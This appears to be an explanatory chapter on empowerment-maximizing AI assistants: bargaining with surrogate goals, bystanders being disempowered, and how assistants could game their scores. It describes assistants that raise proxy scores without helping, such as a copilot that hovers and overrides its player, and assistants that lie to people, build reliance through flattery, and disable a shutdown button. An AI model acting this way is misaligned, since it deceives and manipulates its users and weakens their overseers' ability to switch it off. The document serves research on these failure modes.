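A *surrogate goal* gives threats a harmless target instead of trying to stop them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same expense. If the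 agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

For Ana, the surrogate could be a gate on Carl's land that leads nowhere, which the assistant treats as the road. Suppose the assistant pays two times in three and Carl always carries out a refused threat. The gate then raises Ana's average from 2.67 bits to 3.33, because Carl's refused threats no longer affect her. Carl does as well as before, so he has no reason to object, but the gate doesn't save any vans.

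Alice has to believe that the agent cares as much about the surrogate as about the original target. Even then she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, though this would backfire if she ignored the surrogate. Unlike never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side or require Bob to work out how strong his bargaining position is.

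An assistant that maximizes empowerment already cares about many things its user doesn't want, such as Ana's road to the distant towns. These don't work as surrogate goals, because a good surrogate replaces a threat that would have hurt the user, while the unused road lets Carl make a threat he otherwise couldn't.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario and measured whether the models gave in to the two threats equally often.

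Just telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the responses best. A method with three separate prompts did almost as well: the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. This method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money was at risk of burning but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning.

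These models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. The experiments had no live opponent, so they don't show whether a real Alice would switch to the harmless threat. More worrying for Ana, even strong models in preliminary tests often gave in to pointless threats, such as one to bake pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to add instructions against this.

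### Agreeing to a better version of the same conflict

Surrogate goals are a special case of *safe Pareto improvements*, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. These are agreements made before a conflict that leave no one worse off, however the conflict would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. A simple compromise can fail here, because each player may expect the other to swerve.

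Instead, the players agree to play with tokens. Each secretly writes "dare" or "swerve", and they have bound themselves in advance to real actions for each combination. A payoff of v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5. Two dares now give each player −2 instead of −9, two swerves give each 4, and a lone darer still gets 5 while the other now gets 3. The players' incentives are the same as before, so they should play the token game as they would have played the original, and neither has to admit who would have backed down.

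The players have to produce these payoffs through their actions. In the example, one player also has a third action, conceding, which a sensible player would never choose. It gives the other player 8 and the conceder nothing. If only the other player dares, this player concedes and receives a payment of 3 from the darer, which leaves the darer with 5 and the conceder with 3. If both dare, they draw lots between really daring and really swerving, with a 5 in 12 chance of daring, which gives each an expected payoff of −2.

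*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) constructs similar agreements for players who let computer programs act for them. If both programs support what the paper calls renegotiation, they replace any wasteful outcome with one that is better for both players.

Chicken resembles two assistants blocking each other more than it resembles Carl's threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, in a two-player game where the players can also bind themselves to destroy some of their own payoff, no such token agreement exists if the game already has two different efficient outcomes. Carl's game has two, one where he makes no threat and one where he gets the van, and neither can be improved for one player without hurting the other. So their theorem rules out that kind of token agreement here. A surrogate goal avoids the problem because the assistant plays the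 game on Ana's behalf, and its payoffs can differ from hers.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that agreements become possible in almost any game that is not constant-sum if players can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the tokens. In their randomly generated games, payments between players also made improvements substantially more frequent. But payments require something that both sides value and can transfer, and one person's empowerment does not meet that requirement.

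### Assistants that crowd out other people

A rival can also take away someone's options without making a threat, by using an assistant that increases the rival's own empowerment. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often this happens in simulated grids called Disempower-Grid. Each 5×5 grid contains walls, boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander try to reach their goals, and whenever one of them does, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant serves only the user.

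The researchers generated 400 layouts at random, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. The weakest assistant had a body on the grid and could only push boxes next to it. The next could also pull them. A third had no body and could move any box at any time, and the strongest could also freeze the bystander for three steps. At each level they trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment and another to help the user reach their goal. They call the second objective goal inference, though according to their appendix this assistant could observe the user's goal directly.

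They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode, with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random, and counted the bystander as disempowered if the total was lower. The rates therefore measure how often bystanders lost power, but not how much.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts with disempowerment, empowerment objective | Layouts with disempowerment, goal inference |
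|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives is too large to be due to chance for the two stronger assistants, but not for the two weaker ones. Outcomes did not get steadily worse as the assistants' ability increased. Yang and colleagues suspect that an empowerment-maximizing assistant that can move any box has so many ways to help the user that it is less likely to hurt the bystander by accident.

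An assistant that is trained on the user's goal and can freeze the bystander does so repeatedly when the bystander tries to move near the user. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the bystander's movements act as noise that makes it harder for the user to reach the goal, and that freezing removes this noise. The empowerment objective gives the assistant less reason to freeze the bystander. Its estimator simulates three steps ahead and assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it already allows for those movements. The bystander's protection would then depend on a simplifying assumption, and a more accurate estimator might remove that protection. The fall from 31% to 27% when the assistant gains the power to freeze is also within the margin of error.

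Yang and colleagues looked at what the assistants did in the layouts with the most disempowerment. An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal for the rest of the episode. This happened under the empowerment objective but not under goal inference. An assistant that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage out of them and stood in it. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box trapping them because freeing them did nothing for the user.

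Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which disempowerment must occur. They consider actions that help the user and hurt the bystander, and count how much more often the trained assistant takes them than the random one does. Closing a bottleneck is such an action if it leaves the user more empowered and the bystander with fewer reachable places. If the excess number of these actions, multiplied by the smallest loss per action, is greater than everything the bystander gains in other ways, the bystander loses overall. For example, if the excess is ten actions and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits, the bystander loses overall unless its other gains total at least 2 bits. The condition follows almost directly from adding up gains and losses, but it shows which quantities to measure.

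As a remedy, the researchers trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it on 110 further layouts, in which a person needs to pick up a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, the assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached significantly fewer, so someone who pays for an assistant might not choose the joint version. The joint version also needs to know what actions each bystander can take, which is hard in a crowd. It weights both people equally, whereas Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power would give more weight to whoever had less.

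In all of these experiments, the user and the bystander followed fixed policies, taking the shortest path to their goals. They never learned, retaliated or changed their behaviour to influence the assistant, so the results aren't evidence about strategic rivals. Yang and colleagues name bystanders who adapt as an important next step. Still, a shopkeeper might be able to squeeze out a competitor just by using an ordinary assistant in a loading bay they share. The shopkeeper wouldn't have to tell the assistant to harm anyone, so intent would be hard to prove.

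### Reversing the sign

Someone who wants to cause harm can design an assistant to do it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its method can easily be adapted to one chosen person, and that changing a sign makes it minimize empowerment. The paper suggests that people could use this to handicap their political opponents.

The features that make the original method convenient also make the reversed one dangerous. It doesn't need to know what the target wants, only to observe what they do and what happens afterwards. (The paper calls this need to observe people's actions a limitation, since it can be difficult in practice. In this case the difficulty protects the target.)

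A reversed assistant would also make extortion easier. Carl happened to own the land under Ana's road, but a system that minimizes her empowerment could search for whichever bottleneck hurts her most, including some she hasn't noticed. Carl could offer to switch it off for a price. Since it would keep running without any action from him, she would have more reason to believe that the harm would continue until she paid.

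### Two assistants and one bottleneck

Yang and colleagues' bystander had no assistant. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben each have one that maximizes only its own user's empowerment, and that eight restaurants in town each have one table left on Saturday. Hammond and colleagues describe an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would naturally do this.

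If neither assistant books ahead, whoever decides first has nine options, counting staying at home, and the other has eight, which gives them 3.2 and 3 bits of empowerment. If only Ana's assistant books, and it takes every table, she has 3.2 bits and Ben, who can only stay at home, has none. If both assistants rush to book and get four tables each, Ana and Ben have 2.3 bits each, which is less than either would have if neither assistant had booked. Six restaurants are also left with an empty table.

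Language models that don't aim to maximize empowerment have also struggled to share. In a 2024 test of 15 models on shared fishing, grazing and pollution problems, described by Hammond and colleagues, the best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that counts every table as an option has an extra reason to take more than its user needs.

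Some bottlenecks can't be divided. If two assistants both try to hold the narrow passage from Disempower-Grid, neither user gets through, which makes this a game of Chicken. The assistants could use tokens to decide who gives way, if both had agreed to this beforehand.

An assistant that holds all eight tables could also sell one back. Carl had to pay to close his road, but this assistant need only keep its bookings to carry out its threat. So k = 0 in the earlier condition, and the demand is worth making even if the other side rarely pays. A limit of one booking per person would prevent this and give both users about 3 bits again. The restaurants would probably have to enforce the limit, because if only one assistant kept to it, that assistant's user could be left with nowhere to eat.

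## Can the assistant raise its own score without helping anyone?

Booking all eight tables at least gives Ana eight places to eat, but an assistant can also raise its score in ways that give her nothing. Random error in an estimate makes some scores too high and others too low, whereas an assistant that searches for high scores tends to end up in situations where its score is too high. This can happen even if nobody has misled it and it doesn't intend to cheat.

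### A screen that repeats what you type

Empowerment, as originally defined, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what its own sensors register later. Suppose Ana uses a terminal with 32 keys, and the assistant chooses which program she gets. The echo command prints whatever she types, so twenty keystrokes can produce 32²⁰ different screens, which is 100 bits. With a program that books trains, the same keystrokes might lead to only 500 different bookings, or about 9 bits. An assistant maximizing her empowerment would therefore give her the echo command. Mirrors would also raise her empowerment, because every movement she makes changes what she sees, even if she is locked in a room.

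Later work instead mostly measures how actions affect the state of the world. This solves the mirror problem, since a reflection adds nothing to the positions Ana's body can already take, but not the echo command problem, because text on a screen is also part of the world.

Critics of empowerment have proposed a harder case, in which the person's control over the world is real but useless. Suppose Ana has a box with ten switches. The box encrypts their setting and uses the result to choose one of 1,024 futures. Each setting leads to a different future, so she has 10 bits of empowerment. But she can't work out the cipher, so her chance of getting the future she wants is 1 in 1,024. Likewise, a safe counts as one Ana can open because some sequence of digits opens it, even if she doesn't know the sequence.

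Individual power gives a better result for the box. At ζ = 2, the sum inside the logarithm is 1,024 × (1/1,024)², or 1/1,024, which gives −10 bits. (Under Heitzig and Potham's rule that at least one goal always holds already, the result would be about 0 bits.) If Ana could read the cipher, the sum would be 1,024 and she would have 10 bits. This 20-bit difference comes entirely from the human model. A model that allowed for slips of the hand but assumed that people know what each switch does would give the box far too high a score.

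### Ten lamps

An assistant that maximizes empowerment can raise its score by giving people control over things that don't matter to them. Suppose it can give Ana one of two control panels. The first has four buttons, which reliably bring a taxi, a doctor, a hot meal or a visit from Ben. The second has ten switches for ten lamps in an empty warehouse. The buttons give her 2 bits of empowerment. The switches give her 10 bits, because the lamps can form 1,024 patterns, so the assistant will choose the switches.

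Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this (their Proposition 2). Their assistant can either let a person move towards four goals or block the goals and free a board of seven on/off toggles. With the board, the person can flip one toggle or none at each of three steps, which makes 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the goals open, the person can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. The advantage of the useless board grows without limit as the number of toggles and steps increases.

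They argue that most of the ways someone could affect the world don't matter to any of that person's goals. People care whether a room is clean, for example, but not where each particle of dust is.

To connect empowerment with individual power, they introduce *goal revelation*, the number of bits an observer would learn, on average, about which goal the person was pursuing by watching what happens. If people usually get what they aim for, an observer can guess their aims from the results, so high individual power guarantees a minimum of goal revelation. A person's goal can affect the world only through their actions, so goal revelation can't exceed the information those actions carry into the future, which can't exceed empowerment, the most information they could carry. High individual power therefore guarantees a minimum of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee high individual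 power. With the toggle board, empowerment is 9 bits and goal revelation is zero.

In the simulations mentioned earlier, individual power and empowerment correlated, but every outcome in those random environments was a possible goal, so the simulations did not test a case like the lamps.

### Crossed wires

Goal revelation would be a poor target too. Suppose an electrician crosses the wires behind Ana's four buttons, so that the taxi button brings the doctor, the doctor button brings a meal, and so on. An observer who knows the wiring can still tell exactly what she wanted, so goal revelation stays at 2 bits, but she never gets what she asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove (Proposition 3) that no statistic that ignores which outcome belongs to which goal can detect the crossed wiring. In their smallest example, a person with two goals gets the intended one 90% of the time with correct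 wiring and never with crossed wiring, but goal revelation is 0.9 bits in both cases.

The next table shows the three measures for Ana's panels, assuming that she ignores the lamps, which have nothing to do with her goals, and guesses at random with the box.

| What Ana has | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of getting what she aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working buttons | 2 | 2 | 100% |
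| Four buttons with crossed wires | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Ten lamps | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| A box that encrypts ten switches | 10 | 0 | 0.1% |

Only the last column singles out the working buttons, and the assistant has to calculate it from the human model. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that their guarantee holds for the modeled person, and for the real person only as far as the model is accurate. If the assistant assumes that Ana already knows about the crossed wires, it calculates that she will press the taxi button to call a doctor, so her chance is 100% in both of the first two rows. It then has no reason to repair the wiring or tell her about it.

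The list of goals is the other weak point. Heitzig and Potham suggested dropping the list and treating every state of the world as a goal, so that nobody could manipulate it. But every pattern of lamps would then be a goal, and because Ana could attain all 1,024, her individual power in front of the lamps would be 10 bits, the same as her empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that maximizes individual power can game the choice of goals, and they announce a companion manuscript on this problem and a change in architecture to fix it.

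They also derive a lower limit on goal revelation that a monitor could calculate from records of use. It depends on how often people attain their intended goal and on how many of the possible goals they attain on average, intended or not. An assistant could raise this limit by being deliberately unhelpful. If it always delivered the three things that Ana didn't ask for, the limit would reach its maximum of 2 bits, because the missing item would show what she wanted. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore recommend using the limit for monitoring but not as a reward in training.

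### The lander that wouldn't land

Outside small environments, assistants have to optimize an approximation of empowerment, which can have loopholes of its own. In their study with real people, Du and colleagues approximated empowerment as the variance of the end points of ten random simulated futures.

They first tested the idea in their grid world, where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a corner or in the centre until the helper moved the blocks. When the helper used a more direct measure of empowerment, the number of distinct end states in 1,000 simulated futures, the person always reached the goal, in about five steps on average. When it used the variance instead, the person reached the goal in 99% of trials from the corner and 100% from the centre, but needed seven to nine steps.

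In the main study, 20 people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot, which couldn't see the flags, could change the player's commands. It was rewarded for successful landings, plus a bonus for variance multiplied by a small weight. Each participant played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it. The bonus made the craft slower and more stable, though some of this came from reducing the player's control of the side thrusters.

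When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. This is the clearest observed case of an assistant raising this kind of score without helping. Landing lowers the score because a craft on the ground can't go anywhere, while a hovering one can still go in many directions. The player and the copilot steer the same craft, so the variance used as the score doesn't show which of them is in control.

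Some advocates of empowerment reply that the game is too short, and that landing would keep the most options open if the game included limited fuel and a life after the mission. That may well be true of this game, but people often want to do things that permanently reduce their options, and an assistant shouldn't hinder them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has a child and so has far fewer choices of holiday destination.

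Variance also has a loophole that Du and colleagues didn't observe, although they acknowledge that using variance assumes equal noise everywhere. If a faulty mechanism sends Ana through one of eight doors at random, she has no empowerment, but her simulated futures spread over all eight rooms, just as they would if the doors worked. The copilot could likewise earn a bonus by steering the lander into gusty wind.

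### Hiding the keys

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces random simulations with trained networks. One network learns to predict which later states are likely from the current situation and the person's action, and another learns to predict them from the situation alone. The assistant's reward is the difference between their predictions, which estimates how much information the action gives about later states.

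In the grid world with two blocks, the new assistant did about as well as the method of Du and colleagues but learned more slowly. With five to ten blocks it did much better, while the older method did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers then tested the new assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a program trained to imitate people playing the human. In one cramped kitchen the new assistant scored 91, a random one 69 and the older method 5. These scores measured performance in the game, not estimated empowerment, so here a higher estimate went with real help.

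Effective empowerment depends on what people actually do, and an assistant could exploit this even with a perfect estimator. Suppose Ana leaves through the same door every morning, so her actions carry 0 bits about where she will be. One night the assistant hides her keys in one of eight rooms. In the morning she picks a room at random to search, and that choice carries 3 bits. The assistant has raised Ana's effective empowerment by making her behavior less predictable.

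The paper warns that the assistant could game its reward if it could restrict what it observes. For example, suppose Ben is locked in either the left or the right room and knocks on the nearest outside wall. An assistant that knows where he is learns nothing from the knock, but one that looks away during the knock and looks back later finds that the knock predicted where he would be. It then credits him with 1 bit of empowerment, though he can't leave the room. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because the method assumes that the assistant and the person share the same view of the world. They didn't show anything like the hidden keys either.

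Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate maximum rather than effective empowerment, using only recorded data. Their method is for an agent exploring on its own behalf, not for an assistant. They note that estimates based on current behaviour can fall far below the maximum. An assistant scored on maximum empowerment would have no reason to hide Ana's keys, since she could already walk into all eight rooms.

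Garg and colleagues' method needed protection against a different loophole. In a perfectly predictable world with continuous positions, two futures count as fully distinct however close together they are. With sixteen futures and a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate would reach its maximum of 3.96 bits even if they all ended within a millimetre of each other. They therefore add noise to the actions, which makes nearby futures hard to tell apart. An assistant for people would need something similar, or it could earn a high score by offering sixteen nearly identical options.

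### Finishing the obvious part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied effective empowerment to a code-completion assistant. They reasoned that a programmer typing a predictable passage has little influence on the program, so the assistant should write that part and stop where a real decision begins. To find such points, their method, Empower, cuts existing programs off at random places and uses a language model to estimate how likely each continuation is. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.

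Empower learned from a language model's attempts at 4,138 programming puzzles. In tests on 554 other puzzles, with another model playing the programmer, it led to more correct programs than any of the alternatives tested. Eighteen people then used both Empower and an untrained assistant whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text). Seventy-eight per cent said they would rather use Empower. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. They also rated its suggestions as more relevant 61% of the time, but with so few participants this could be due to chance.

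An assistant can raise its acceptance rate without helping much by offering only suggestions it is sure people will take. Each person accepted roughly 17 of about 208 suggestions from Empower and 21 of about 333 from the other assistant, so Empower had the higher rate but fewer accepted suggestions. Ellis and colleagues saw a related effect in their simulations, where limiting suggestions to ten tokens gave two of the models an acceptance rate close to Empower's but fewer correct programs. They therefore prefer a score that counts only correct programs and falls as the programmer has to read and write more. For example, a correct program scores 0.82 if the programmer had to read 1,000 tokens and write 200. They used this score only with simulated programmers, and their main results for real people concern preferences, accepted suggestions and deletions.

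The method estimates effective empowerment by measuring how unpredictable the next piece of text is, which gives an upper bound. Text can be hard to predict without being important. If a programmer chooses one of sixteen equally likely names for a variable, the choice counts as 4 bits but makes no difference to what the program does. A typo that the programmer corrects at once is also unpredictable, though it doesn't even affect the finished text.

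An assistant that received the empowerment estimate as a reward while working could raise its score by filling a program with choices that don't matter. Empower didn't do this in the experiments, and its training gives it little opportunity to, because it learns to copy selected passages and is never rewarded for steering the programmer towards unpredictable text. Training on fixed examples may be one of the better defences against this kind of gaming, although it also prevents the assistant from discovering new ways to help.

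### Changing the person

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the person. Suppose one assistant earns money and gives it to Ana, while another persuades her to care mainly about money, so she earns more herself. Both increase what she can do later, but only the first leaves her wishes unchanged. Critics argue that the definition of empowerment does not distinguish between the two cases.

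A very capable assistant might make money faster by itself than by changing Ana, but a chat assistant that can only talk to her has little to work with except persuasion. Requiring the assistant to preserve her identity, on the grounds that it would otherwise be increasing someone else's power, may not prevent this. The assistant would only need to satisfy whatever test of identity its designers chose, and a test lenient enough to let people change their minds may also allow the assistant to change Ana in this way.

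Heitzig and Potham's formula gives some protection, because the assistant evaluates every goal on the list whatever Ana wants. Persuading her to swap one goal for another doesn't raise the score by itself, but changing how she would pursue every goal can. Suppose she has saved enough for any one of sixteen trips, which gives her 4 bits. Once she has taken a trip, the money is spent and she has 0 bits. If the assistant refused to book a trip, its score would fall immediately, because the score depends on what she could attain if she tried.

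If the assistant instead persuades her always to wait a year before spending a large sum, she still reaches whichever goal she has, but later. With a discount factor of 0.99 a month and ζ = 2, the delay lowers her empowerment by 0.35 bits at first, but she keeps between 3.65 and 4 bits for another twelve months. A year later, the assistant has the same reason to recommend waiting again. Advocates of empowerment largely accept that it favours saving over spending, and some propose combining it with a learned model of what people want in the short term.

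### Convenient beliefs

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane that Ana and Ben share, and moving it takes two people. If both come, each will have eight options. Someone who stays at home has two options, and someone who comes alone loses the day and has only one. Each expects the other to stay at home, so neither comes, and aggregate power at ξ = 1 is 0 bits. If the assistant falsely tells each of them that the other has promised to come, both come and aggregate power rises to 2 bits.

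Both neighbours are better off here, and Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise aggregate power. But a lie can raise aggregate power and still hurt the person who believes it. Suppose five neighbours, including Ben, have four options each. If Ben gives up his free day, he will have two options and the others will have eight each. He would do it only if he thought they would do the same for him, and they won't. If the assistant tells him they will, aggregate power rises from −0.32 bits to 0 at ξ = 1. The lie makes no difference at ξ = 2 and lowers aggregate power at higher values.

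One proposed remedy is to penalize the assistant for the difference between what people believe about each other and what its model of humans predicts. This would discourage the lie to Ben, because the model predicts that nobody will return the favour. It wouldn't discourage the lie about the tree, because once Ana and Ben have heard it, both will come, so their beliefs match the model's prediction. The penalty also depends on the model being accurate. An assistant with an overly optimistic model would be rewarded for spreading its mistakes.

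Heitzig and Potham call such optimism "wishful thinking". In an earlier example, a person with choosing ability β = 3 had about 2.4 bits of power with their best menu, and a person with β = 1 had about 0.1. If the evidence about someone fits both values, an assistant can raise its score by about 2.3 bits by assuming the higher one. A person whose β is really 1 would then get about nineteen options and pick the one they intended 13% of the time, compared with 73% on a menu of two.

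A designer could train the human model only to predict people accurately, so that the score does not influence the model. The assistant would still affect which evidence the model learns from, and could avoid situations that might show how badly someone chooses.

### Advice that people stop checking

The most gradual way to change a person is to get them used to following advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an advisor that can only talk. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the advisor's own messages change this fraction:

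ε_next = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, for example through flattery, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. In Oberman's example, someone checks an assistant's driving directions at first. The directions are usually right, so they stop checking, and a year later they can't find the way alone.

The advisor in this model receives approval as its reward, and people who rely on it approve more. In one example, a message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units now but closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance, which raises approval in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later gain from the first such message is worth 0.097 units in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The advisor's best policy therefore never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. A safety check before launch would miss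 this, because each message looks harmless and the harm depends on how long the relationship lasts.

This result is theoretical and its advisor doesn't maximize empowerment, but an assistant that does could have the same incentive. Suppose Ana reaches a chosen place 50% of the time on her own and 90% of the time when she follows the assistant's directions. If she follows them half the time, her chance is 70%, so her individual power has risen. Oberman instead measures what a person can guarantee no matter what the advisor says. If the assistant turned against her, her chance would be 25%, so by this measure relying on it has halved her power.

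To guard against dependence, Heitzig and Potham have the assistant allow for a chance that it will turn hostile. This removes the incentive here only if that chance is more than 44% by the time she needs directions.

Oberman also finds that a fixed upper limit on ε caps how much of their guaranteed power a person can lose, but the advisor may still have an incentive to build reliance up to that limit. Erasing the advisor's memory often enough removes this incentive, though a very trusting user may still follow bad advice within a session. Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened.

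Relying on an empowerment-maximizing assistant could also make it harder to switch off. In a toy model, Heitzig and Potham find that their assistant would usually disable a button that destroys it but keep a pause button working. It might also disable the pause button if people would have much less power without its help, and the difference in power grows if Ana's sense of direction fades.

### Does softer maximization help?

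Heitzig and Potham use soft maximization as a general protection against actions that only seem empowering. How well it works depends on how large the false gains are and how many actions produce them.

The ten lamps score 8 bits higher on empowerment than the four working buttons, so an assistant with β_r = 1 chooses the lamps 256 times as often. Reducing this to twice as often would require β_r = 1/8, but the assistant would then choose an action that is really one bit better only 1.09 times as often as the alternative. Lowering β_r weakens the preference for real gains as well as false ones. It does help when a false gain is only slightly larger than a real one. If an action falsely seems two bits better than the best honest one, a full maximizer always chooses it, while an assistant with β_r = 1 chooses it 80% of the time.

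Individual power makes the false gains smaller because one person's power, in bits, cannot exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals on the list. With sixteen goals, the error for one person is at most 4 bits, so at β_r = 1 a useless action is at most sixteen times as likely as it should be. A more realistic list might have thousands of goals and allow much larger errors.

Softness can make things worse when there are many ways to cheat. Suppose one action really gives Ana an extra bit, and a hundred useless ones each seem to give her half a bit. A full maximizer always chooses the real one, but an assistant with β_r = 1 chooses it only 1.4% of the time, and one with β_r = 5 only 5%. Many important actions are also hard to reverse. If the assistant has a 1% chance at each step of doing something that permanently makes the score useless as a guide, it has a 63% chance of doing so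 within a hundred steps.

Heitzig and Potham also mention using the score as a constraint on an assistant that has some other task. For example, the assistant might not be allowed to let the score's long-term total fall below its starting value. The assistant then has no reason to install lamps just to raise the score. But if removing Ana's four buttons made its task easier, and lamps counted toward the score, it could install lamps to make up for the loss.

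## How are assistants that infer goals gamed?

An assistant that estimates people's goals has little reason to install ten lamps in an empty warehouse, because nobody wants to control them. However, it learns what people want from what they do and say, so they can mislead it by changing either. Whether they gain by doing so depends mostly on how many people it serves.

### One person

Suppose the helper now tries to work out what the neighbours want, and on Saturday it serves only Ana. A trip to the market is worth 0.6 to her, the library 0.4 and the beach nothing. The helper drives her wherever it believes she most wants to go, so if she pretends to love the beach, it takes her there. Because she and the helper are trying to maximize the same thing, lying to it can't help her and can leave her worse off.

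Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) turn this argument into a proposition in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In their model, a person sends the assistant a list of choices between pairs of options. For each pair, she names the one she prefers or says that she can't tell them apart. The assistant uses the list to estimate how much she values other things, then recommends something new and either goes ahead with it, does nothing or lets her decide. The proposition is that she always does best by sending an honest list. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached the same conclusion earlier that year.

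The result assumes that the assistant cares only about Ana's payoff and that she loses nothing by sending the list. It also assumes that both sides know how the assistant forms its first guess and how small a difference Ana can notice, and that the assistant takes the list at face value. If its designers expected exaggeration and made it halve every stated preference, Ana would have to double hers to be understood.

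Benavoli and colleagues also describe an exception. If Ana's choices contain random errors and she knows in advance which way she will err, her best message may be a misleading one that agrees with the error. They expect honesty to be best again when Ana and the assistant interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to future work.

### Two people in one car

Now Ben comes along, and there is only one trip. The market is worth nothing to him, the library 0.4 and the beach 0.6. The helper asks each of them to divide one point among the three places, adds up the answers and drives to the place with the highest total. (The values come from a footnote by Fickinger and colleagues, whose work comes up below, but the game does not.)

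If both are honest, the library wins with 0.8, against 0.6 each for the market and the beach. If Ana gives her whole point to the market, it wins with 1.0, against 0.6 for the beach and 0.4 for the library.

| What they tell the helper | Where they go | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | Library | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only Ana exaggerates | Market | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only Ben exaggerates | Beach | 0 | 0.6 |
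| Both exaggerate | Market or beach, by coin toss | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ana and Ben each do better by exaggerating, whatever the other does, so they end up with 0.3 each when they could have had 0.4. Limiting everyone to one point doesn't prevent this. Ana would only have needed to claim 0.75 for the market and 0.25 for the library, which is hard to tell apart from an honest opinion.

A better way of combining people's answers would not solve the problem in general. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, proved in the 1970s, applies to any rule that picks one outcome from people's rankings. If at least three outcomes can win and no single person always gets their way, there is some situation in which someone gets a better result by misreporting their ranking.

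Voters have no reason to lie when there are only two possible outcomes, because voting against the one they prefer can only help the other. They also have no reason to lie when one person decides everything. Gibbard showed in 1978 that letting chance play a part adds little. A rule that nobody can manipulate must then be a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or let a single person choose from a fixed menu.

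### Learning from demonstrations

Many assistants infer goals by watching people act instead of asking them for rankings. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to an assistant that watches several people perform a task and then acts to maximize their total reward. It treats each demonstration as a vote and the assistant's later behaviour as the outcome. The theorem applies when people care little about the demonstration itself.

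One experiment used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward from behaviour. Two simulated people each walked a route through a small grid, and the robot inferred one reward from both routes. A solver then looked for the second person's best route. When the first person wanted something similar, the second did best by walking their own preferred route. When the first person wanted something entirely different, the solver found that a misleading route served the second person better.

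Misleading the robot is easy because it matches its behaviour to the average of the demonstrations. Suppose Ana wants the robot to spend eight hours a week in the garden, and Ben demonstrates two. Ana can get this by demonstrating 14, which brings the average to eight. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), an expanded version from later that year, shows that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so we can't count on the difficulty of the calculation to deter manipulators.

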